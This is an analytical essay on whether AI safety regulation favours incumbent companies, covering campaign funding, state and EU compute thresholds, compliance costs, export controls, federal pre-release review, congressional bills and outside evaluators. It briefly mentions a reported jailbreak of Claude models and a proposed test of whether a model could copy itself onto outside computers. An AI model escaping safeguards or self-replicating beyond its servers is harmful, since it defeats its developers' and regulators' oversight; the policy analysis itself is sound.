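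Campaign money is more revealing because the committees that spend it announce their aims. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

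On these figures, the side that wanted lighter rules began with at least five times as much money as the other side. The committees' funding also shows that the leading companies do not all lobby for the same thing. If strict rules protected all the incumbents, Brockman and Meta would probably have joined Anthropic in funding the campaign for them. They may have judged that rules would cost them more than any protection was worth, or that Anthropic would benefit at their expense.

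The prospect of donations can also influence officials. Andreessen's firm said in 2023 that it would oppose candidates who stood in the way of America's technological future. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm would oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. They counted more than 1,000 signatures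 within a week.

The statement is about Anthropic's conduct, not its lobbying, but it complicates the story of bootleggers and Baptists because some of the people Andreessen would call Baptists have publicly turned against the company that supposedly profits from their cause. That makes a coordinated campaign less likely, though the theory doesn't require the two groups to coordinate or like each other.

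Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitments is consistent with more than one motive. A company that sincerely feared AI might decide that stopping alone would only let others overtake it, and so ask for rules that bind everyone, but a company that wanted to slow its rivals would ask for the same rules. Internal documents could help distinguish these motives, as they did with Purdue, but no comparable archive from an AI company is public.

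Without such documents, the best evidence about motives comes from cases where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic faced such a case when it drafted its own federal bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress in 2026. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already under discussion.

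## AI safety disclosure laws that apply above a size threshold

SB 53 has two size tests. One is the $500 million exemption that Amodei cited in defending the law, and the other is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. New York has adopted both tests, while the European Union (EU) uses only a compute threshold. These laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risks. They don't require a patented technique, so no company can charge its competitors for a licence, but they could still favour the largest companies if complying costs every company about the same amount.

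| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Training operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue for full duties | over $500 million | over $500 million | no test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
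| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish a short report when releasing it, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger companies must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and report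 to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

So a start-up with little revenue still has some duties, but they are light, and the fines in the table apply only to the larger companies.

New York's governor signed a tougher law in December 2025 and replaced it in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops both and takes most of its definitions from California. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds an unusual condition that bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The condition resembles a licence,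 except that the text gives the regulator no grounds for turning a company down.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the most likely to be covered. New York's regulator will have to publish a list of the companies that file.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, trained with roughly 10²³ operations or more, have documentation and copyright duties.

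A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, but a company can use other adequate means. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Code allows 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health or to property. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time, according to interface, a European think tank.

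The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

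The American and European penalties differ enormously for a large company. At its August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in California's maximum fine about every eight minutes, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be nearly $2 billion. But the EU's maximum is proportionally harsher on companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because they can be fined up to €15 million even though that exceeds 3 per cent. For a company with €50 million in turnover, it is 30 per cent. The Commission would probably not fine a start-up that much, but investors can't be sure.

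### What compliance costs

Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce. The most detailed is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with an earlier, more demanding draft of the EU law, and assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

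| Training operations | Compliance cost per model | Total investment in the model | Compliance as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by about 70 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while investment rises more than thirtyfold. Compliance is therefore close to a fixed cost, which in principle favours larger developers.

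The percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company could reuse. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. €1 million would be roughly 1 to 5 per cent of that.

The US government's estimate for disclosure alone was much lower. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is 333 hours each. Trade groups called the estimate far too low. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. That is weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours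 at $100 an hour would cost only $114,000.

Suppose all these figures are far too low, and a company spends $10 million a year on compliance, enough for 20 people at $500,000 each. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost between $1 billion and $3 billion by late 2027. Spending $10 million on compliance would add about 3 per cent to a training cost of $300 million.

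This expense would be noticeable to a company just above the revenue line, but would hardly deter investors who had already agreed to pay for the computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that a developer's ability to cope with regulation tends to grow with its computing resources. For companies that train frontier models from scratch, these laws add little to an already very high barrier to entry. The toy law was different because a workshop needed almost no capital, so the price of the tests could put it out of business.

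### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold reaches smaller developers as chips get cheaper. It also misses increasingly capable models, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and each unit of computation achieves 2.8 times as much.

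Assume that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today. That is the sum that SB 1047 and New York's original law both set as a minimum alongside the 10²⁶ threshold. At those rates:

| Years from now | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁶ model | Cost of matching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 1 | $71 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $26 million |
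| 2 | $51 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $6.5 million |
| 3 | $36 million | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million |

After three years, a company could cross the American threshold for $36 million. Another company could match today's model for $1.7 million and stay under even the EU's threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the company that spent $36 million, but it would also exempt even more capable models. Lowering it enough to cover the $1.7 million model would also cover many small developers.

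The 2.8 figure is the less certain of the two. It comes from research on older language models, and the example assumes that small developers know the best methods. If algorithms now improve faster, thresholds will become outdated sooner. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that extra computation brings diminishing returns, so cheap models will come close to the leaders' performance. If they are right, training computation will become a worse guide to which models need watching, though they are less sure that their argument holds for models that learn from their own data rather than from human text.

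*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold.

| | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are counts of models rather than companies, and one company may release several. Even the starting count is uncertain, because Brookings wrote that no model had reached 10²⁶ operations and developers rarely publish their training compute.

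One remedy is a threshold that moves with the industry. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, suggest that Britain could regulate models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest model so far. In the forecast's median estimate, the number of models covered would stay between 14 and 16. The rule would keep regulators' attention on the leaders, and newcomers would not come under it just because computing got cheaper. But a model that can help someone make a weapon might no longer be covered once a competitor trained a much larger one, while remaining just as dangerous. A developer also couldn't be sure, before training, whether its model would be covered.

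Governments can also revise a fixed threshold. The European Commission can update the EU's. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. As computing gets cheaper, the revenue test protects small developers in California and New York from most of the burden. The EU has no revenue test, so it has more reason to keep its threshold up to date.

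### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer to base coverage on the company. They give the example of a rule covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

Their main evidence against compute thresholds is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Trained to reason at length before answering, it beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. Part of its ability came from the computation it used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in both subjects, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

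They add that training computation is hard to define. A law would have to specify whether it includes computation used to generate artificial training data, or runs that failed and were restarted. If a model keeps learning after its release, the law would also have to specify when training ends. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

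Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where mismanagement can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, drugs, which regulators approve one by one, rarely become riskier after they leave the factory.

A spending test is also good for competition. If compliance costs $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion on research would pay at most 1 per cent of its research budget, and a start-up would pay nothing. The test would also cover a well-funded developer with few customers. Under SB 53, such a company could train the world's largest model and, if its revenue was below $500 million, have to file little more than the short report and notice of any incidents.

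Companies might try to avoid a spending test by dividing their budgets among subsidiaries. SB 53 already addresses this for revenue by counting affiliates, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law have similar tools. Cheap but dangerous models are a more serious problem. A $1 billion test would miss the $1.7 million model in the worked example by an even wider margin than a compute threshold would. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this way, and that they have no very good answer. Companies could escape a law based on the dangerous abilities themselves by not testing for them, although such a law seems more direct.

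SB 53 falls between the two approaches. Whether it applies depends on a model's training computation, but many of the duties it places on larger companies cover the whole organisation, including its security and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. California still faces the problem of counting computation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, also recommends against using training computation alone to set the threshold. But it warns that tests of a developer's size can miss important companies too, such as DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models. It notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as small by number of employees.

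### When the threshold burdens only the leaders

If only large companies pay, the law gives smaller competitors an advantage. A developer with revenue of $400 million would avoid the assumed $10 million cost, or 2.5 per cent of its revenue. It could also copy whatever was useful from the leaders' published frameworks. These benefits are modest, but their effect is the opposite of the one Sacks described.

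Exempting smaller companies can discourage them from growing past the threshold, as the toy law's revenue limit may. SB 53 is unlikely to discourage growth much, because the extra cost is at most about 2 per cent of revenue even on the generous estimate. New York's fee might matter more, depending on how the regulator divides its expenses among the companies covered. The law says only that the shares must be "pro rata". Equal shares would be the heaviest burden for the smallest company covered, a problem that shares based on revenue would avoid.

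The exemption does make the law less protective. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to pass another law. The exemption therefore relies on the most dangerous models coming from companies with large revenues, at least for now.

### Open-weight models, adapted models and state differences

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies and often doesn't know how people use them. SB 53 doesn't exempt such models, but most of its duties concern what the developer itself writes, does or discovers. The EU's requirement to reduce systemic risks is harder to meet once the weights are public. The EU excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but they must still follow its copyright rules and, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, meet its safety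 duties.

Developers of open-weight models fairly complain that the same rule costs them more than it costs a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but their lack of control over released models also gives regulators reason to worry. Competition could suffer if the EU's rules led Meta or Mistral to keep a model private, because free models limit what the leading companies can charge.

Most companies that adapt existing models seem to avoid direct regulation. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A start-up that cheaply adapts another company's model therefore appears to fall outside the definition, although Cooley advises such companies to check. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original,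 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a systemic-risk model, this means at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $3.3 million at the price assumed earlier. A company that crosses that line takes on all the systemic-risk duties, a much larger increase in obligations than at California's threshold.

A lenient rule on adaptation can also leave powerful models uncovered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes covering a model that starts below the threshold if its developer then uses more than 15 per cent of the original computation to fine-tune it. According to the paper, this would probably affect few developers, since fewer than ten had trained models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. New York's original law also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, but the amended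 version doesn't.

The objection that state laws differ is weaker for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act than for state laws in general. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls their scopes identical apart from a few qualifications, such as New York's exemption for university research. A company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and both states can accept federal incident reports that meet an equivalent standard. Each additional state with its own definitions would add legal work that costs a company with $600 million in revenue about as much as it costs Google. The two existing laws could also diverge, because New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

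## Licences and pre-release approval for AI models

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a licensing plan to the US Senate that went much further than the disclosure laws California and New York later passed. He wanted a new federal agency to license any AI work above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. The agency might test, for example, whether a model could copy itself onto outside computers. Independent experts would check that companies complied. Altman also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

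Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to have existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that industry would easily outmaneuver a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Others, like Andreessen, thought that licensing would mainly protect the companies already in the market.

OpenAI openly supported licences in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI had more competition by then, so a barrier to entry should have been worth more to it. Either keeping competitors out had never been his reason for wanting licences, or he had decided that licences would hurt OpenAI more than its rivals.

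A year later, although Congress had passed no law to create it, the US government was in effect practising pre-release approval, in which a company needs a government body's agreement before it releases a model.

### Export controls on Claude

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Governments mostly use them for goods such as weapons parts and computer chips.

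According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Amazon had flagged a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A company that reports a flaw in a competitor's model can raise that competitor's costs at very little expense to itself, because the government imposes them. Amazon probably wasn't trying to do this, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but the next company to report a flaw may have no stake in the developer.

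Researchers have found jailbreaks for practically every model on the market, so the level of severity that triggers government action matters a great deal. Government and industry had not agreed on that level. A person familiar with the events told Axios that a shared way of rating severity might have made the export controls unnecessary. President Biden had issued an executive order requiring companies to report whether anyone could bypass their safeguards, but President Trump scrapped that requirement.

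Six days after the decision, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for improvising under powers that may not have covered the case and for giving Anthropic no due process, but took no position on whether the jailbreak justified the controls. An appeal would also have been difficult, because the main export control statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

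Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of capturing its regulators, was the first company whose models the government restricted in this way. This counts against the idea that Anthropic controlled the process, but it is little help in judging whether a more regular process would favour large companies.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. The government asked it to start with a small group of "trusted partners" instead, and OpenAI told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, which would mean the limited release lasted less than four weeks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the process as effectively government approval and points out that OpenAI had already seen what happened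 to Anthropic.

Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". The White House denied that it had approved or disapproved the release. By then, the government had also given Anthropic's latest models the go-ahead after talks. Both companies' talks involved several agencies, which sometimes disagreed.

In June President Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a voluntary review for future models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The 30-day limit seems to apply only to the government's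 head start over those partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order rules out a mandatory licence. Mondaq still expects participation to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The tests of models' hacking abilities and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself is not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

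Some of the framework's contents leaked. It covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but has no clear definition of either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Most small developers should therefore escape review, because their models trail the leaders' or because they publish the weights. The exception is a closed-source start-up about to catch up, the kind the leading companies have most reason to fear. It could come under the framework with its first important model, without having seen the rules that its larger competitors helped to review.

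The list of trusted partners is another possible source of favouritism. A cybersecurity company on the list can study a powerful new model, and sell services based on what it learns, before its competitors get access. A place on the list is therefore worth money, and nobody outside the process knows how to get one.

### Three bills in Congress

Five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff of California, objected to the secrecy in August. Their letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) called for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" set in law. By early December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

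| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Senator Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
| What a release requires | Approval in advance | Meeting federal safety standards | No binding federal standard |
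| How the government can stop it | Withhold approval | Commerce Secretary blocks a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Order against a dangerous model |

Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December. It comes closest to what Altman proposed in 2023, because a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. If the review ran late, the company would have to wait. Under FRONTIER, the company could release the model unless the government intervened, so the public would bear the risk of a late review.

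The July version of FRONTIER let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk's summary gives "catastrophic risk" much the same meaning as California's law does. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined "imminent" only as "present or impending", which left the Secretary broad discretion. Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million. The bill used California's compute threshold, and its duties varied with revenue, with thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion. Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to block a model than FRONTIER would, and arguably harder than it is now, as Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

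SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, though it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The sponsors promise due process and civil penalties in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and describe the emergency power as limited to a "serious and immediate danger".

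SAFE AI would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow. Such limits might make AI much safer, but they could also preserve the leaders' position. If the leading company trains with four times as much computation as a challenger, and both double their computation every year, the maximum allowed, the leader will still be using four times as much in ten years. Applying the limit only to models more capable than the best one already released would let the challenger catch up as fast as its funding allowed, while still slowing the most advanced work.

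Unless Congress writes a special procedure into these bills, a company could challenge a refusal in federal court under the general law on agency decisions. The judge would ask whether the agency had stayed within its powers and given sensible reasons, and would probably defer to its technical view of the model. The case could easily take a year, and the model might be out of date by then. Most developers would benefit more from a second review within two or three weeks, by technical staff who took no part in the first.

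### What a delay costs

A well-funded company can more easily survive a delay in approval. A leading company can keep selling last year's model while officials examine the new one. A start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell, and if it spends $40 million a month, it will spend $120 million during a 90-day review.

The model also loses value during the review. At the rates of progress that Gundlach and colleagues use, the cost of matching a model that took $100 million to train falls to about $89 million after 30 days and $71 million after 90. Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 was therefore worth a good deal to any company it covered.

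But approval applies first to the leading companies' newest models. While officials examine GPT-5.6, smaller competitors can sell their existing models and catch up a little. Delay helps incumbents mainly when the company waiting is a newcomer whose model is capable enough to need approval, and so far the known cases have involved Anthropic and OpenAI.

A month's delay costs society much less than it costs the company, since many of the company's customers will use an older model or a competitor's in the meantime. The cost to society is the value of whatever the new model would have done better that month. If this came to $50 million, the review would break even by preventing a $1 billion disaster once in every 20 models. Supporters of these bills mostly fear worse disasters, which would justify a delay even if the review prevented one much less often.

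A disclosure law such as SB 53 can't prevent the release of a dangerous model, because California has no system for approving models before release. A fine comes too late if the harm appears within days or can't be undone.

A review deadline protects newcomers from open-ended delay, but the consequence of the agency missing it matters as much as its length. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release, without power to block it, and that developers be allowed to release a model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an understaffed agency could keep a start-up off the market without ever ruling on its model.

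A compromise would be to let the company sell to a limited group of customers once the deadline passes, while the agency gets one short extension that it must justify in writing. GPT-5.6 started with a limited release of this kind. A limited release gives a start-up some income and the public some protection, provided that the company can choose its own customers from those that meet a published security standard. If officials choose the customers, they will have another way to favour particular firms.

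### Standards, contacts and discretion

Regulators often copy the practices of companies that already do something well, which can be sensible and still benefit those companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written in September, Schiff (2026) described putting independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. He also welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and wanted a law requiring all AI companies to have monitors. A few monitors would have little effect on a company with thousands of employees, but a company with 40 would have to find staff to answer their questions and give them secure access to its systems.

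That is a reason to adjust the requirement for smaller companies, or to let them show in another way that they test honestly, but not to give up on monitors. If the largest companies have the most dangerous models, it makes sense to build the first standards around them. Those standards should describe the result that matters, such as how much a model helps someone trying to break into a power company's network, so that a newcomer with a cheaper safeguard can pass.

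Experience with officials is harder to share. OpenAI and Anthropic have been through a review, and Altman said OpenAI would learn from its first one. An official who has examined three models from one company knows how its tests work and whom to call, and can finish the fourth sooner without meaning to favour anyone. An agency could reduce this advantage by publishing a standard application, meeting early with any developer that asks, and reporting how long it takes to review first-time applicants. But contacts don't guarantee good treatment, as Anthropic found in June.

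Large and small companies both worry about discretion without published criteria, because an official who can refuse a model for undisclosed reasons can use that power to help a friend or punish a critic. A company's risk therefore depends as much on political favour as on its size. According to the Center for American Progress, the government had already acted against Anthropic in a dispute over AI for classified systems, the day before OpenAI signed a contract for the same kind of work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge without the Senate's approval.

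Officials have a fair reason to keep some test details secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help hackers. But an agency can publish the dangers it tests for, the threshold for failing and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret, as examiners do. It could also tell any developer privately whether a planned model is likely to be covered.

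Written reasons would help outsiders judge whether the agency was fair. The public knows that the FDA refused the inhaler makers' preferred date for the CFC ban because the agency published its reasoning. The AI framework leaves no such public record. If the White House granted or refused a request from OpenAI, outsiders could not apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. An agency could publish its reasons with the security details removed.

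### Models that nobody can recall

Even an impartial agency would find it harder to approve open-weight models than models that companies run on their own servers. If someone finds a serious flaw after approval, the agency can have a company-run model withdrawn, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a serious flaw turns up after a model is released. The flaw would do $100 million of damage if the model is hosted and the company can withdraw it, but $5 billion if the weights are public. The expected damage is $5 million for the hosted model and $250 million for the open one. With these invented figures, an agency that weighed costs and benefits properly would require fifty times as much benefit from the open model before approving it.

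That difference would help the leading companies and hurt the universities and small companies that adapt open models. The current framework avoids the problem by exempting open models, which is good for competition but means the releases that are hardest to undo aren't covered. A closed-source company could fairly complain that it has to go through a review while a competitor with an equally capable model can publish it without one.

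An agency could treat open models more evenly by judging each release on the danger it would add. If a new model is no better at hacking or biology than weights that anyone can already download, refusing it protects hardly anybody, so the agency could approve it automatically. Only open models that exceeded this level would need a full review, and some might well fail it. The agency would have to include foreign models when setting the level, since an American refusal can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights.

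### Staff and money

Most of these remedies depend on people who can test a model quickly. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year just to carry out President Trump's existing AI plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

An understaffed agency has to rely on what companies tell it. It will probably find the best-documented applications easiest to approve, and those will tend to come from companies with large safety teams. It may also be slow, which hurts newcomers most, or meet its deadlines by approving models without checking them properly, which defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

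The median forecast of 81 models above the American compute threshold by the end of 2028 implies about 20 new ones a year. If CAISI did nothing else, its present budget would come to about $700,000 per model, and a budget of $84 million would come to about $4 million per model. Congress could fund the agency from general taxes or charge each developer in proportion to its revenue. A fee of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise about $65 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its August 2026 revenue rate, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000. The fees should go to the Treasury, with CAISI's budget set separately, so that the agency doesn't lose income when it refuses a large company's model.

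## Outside evaluators, insurers and industry-run regulators for AI

A government that can't hire enough people to test AI models can make the developers pay someone else to do it. Proposals from the past year would give this work to outside evaluators, insurers or a regulator run by the industry. Such bodies may be quicker and better informed than a government office, but they may also be lenient with a company that chooses, pays and can replace them. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India shows how serious this problem can be.

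### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system for two years:

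- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditor's work.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives rather than the auditors' characters caused the difference.

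The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also dealt with something a technician can measure again. Two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, so repeating an evaluation would prove less. But that room for disagreement makes it easier for an evaluator to soften a finding without anyone noticing, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

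### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on AI. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the bill would require leading developers to get an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, a first for a US state. The state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The rule would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to the Chinese news summary *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (CFi.CN, 2026).

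An amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its safety documents. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, how far the models could automate AI research, and whether the company's risk report was complete. Evaluators would publish the results, with limited redactions, within 30 days of giving them to the company.

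The amendment requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer and to tell the state's attorney general about their funding and their other work for the company. But the developer chooses the evaluator and may pay it market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The amendment also has no rule on dismissal, so the developer could replace the evaluator with a more agreeable one four months later. So far, these rules are close to Gujarat's old system.

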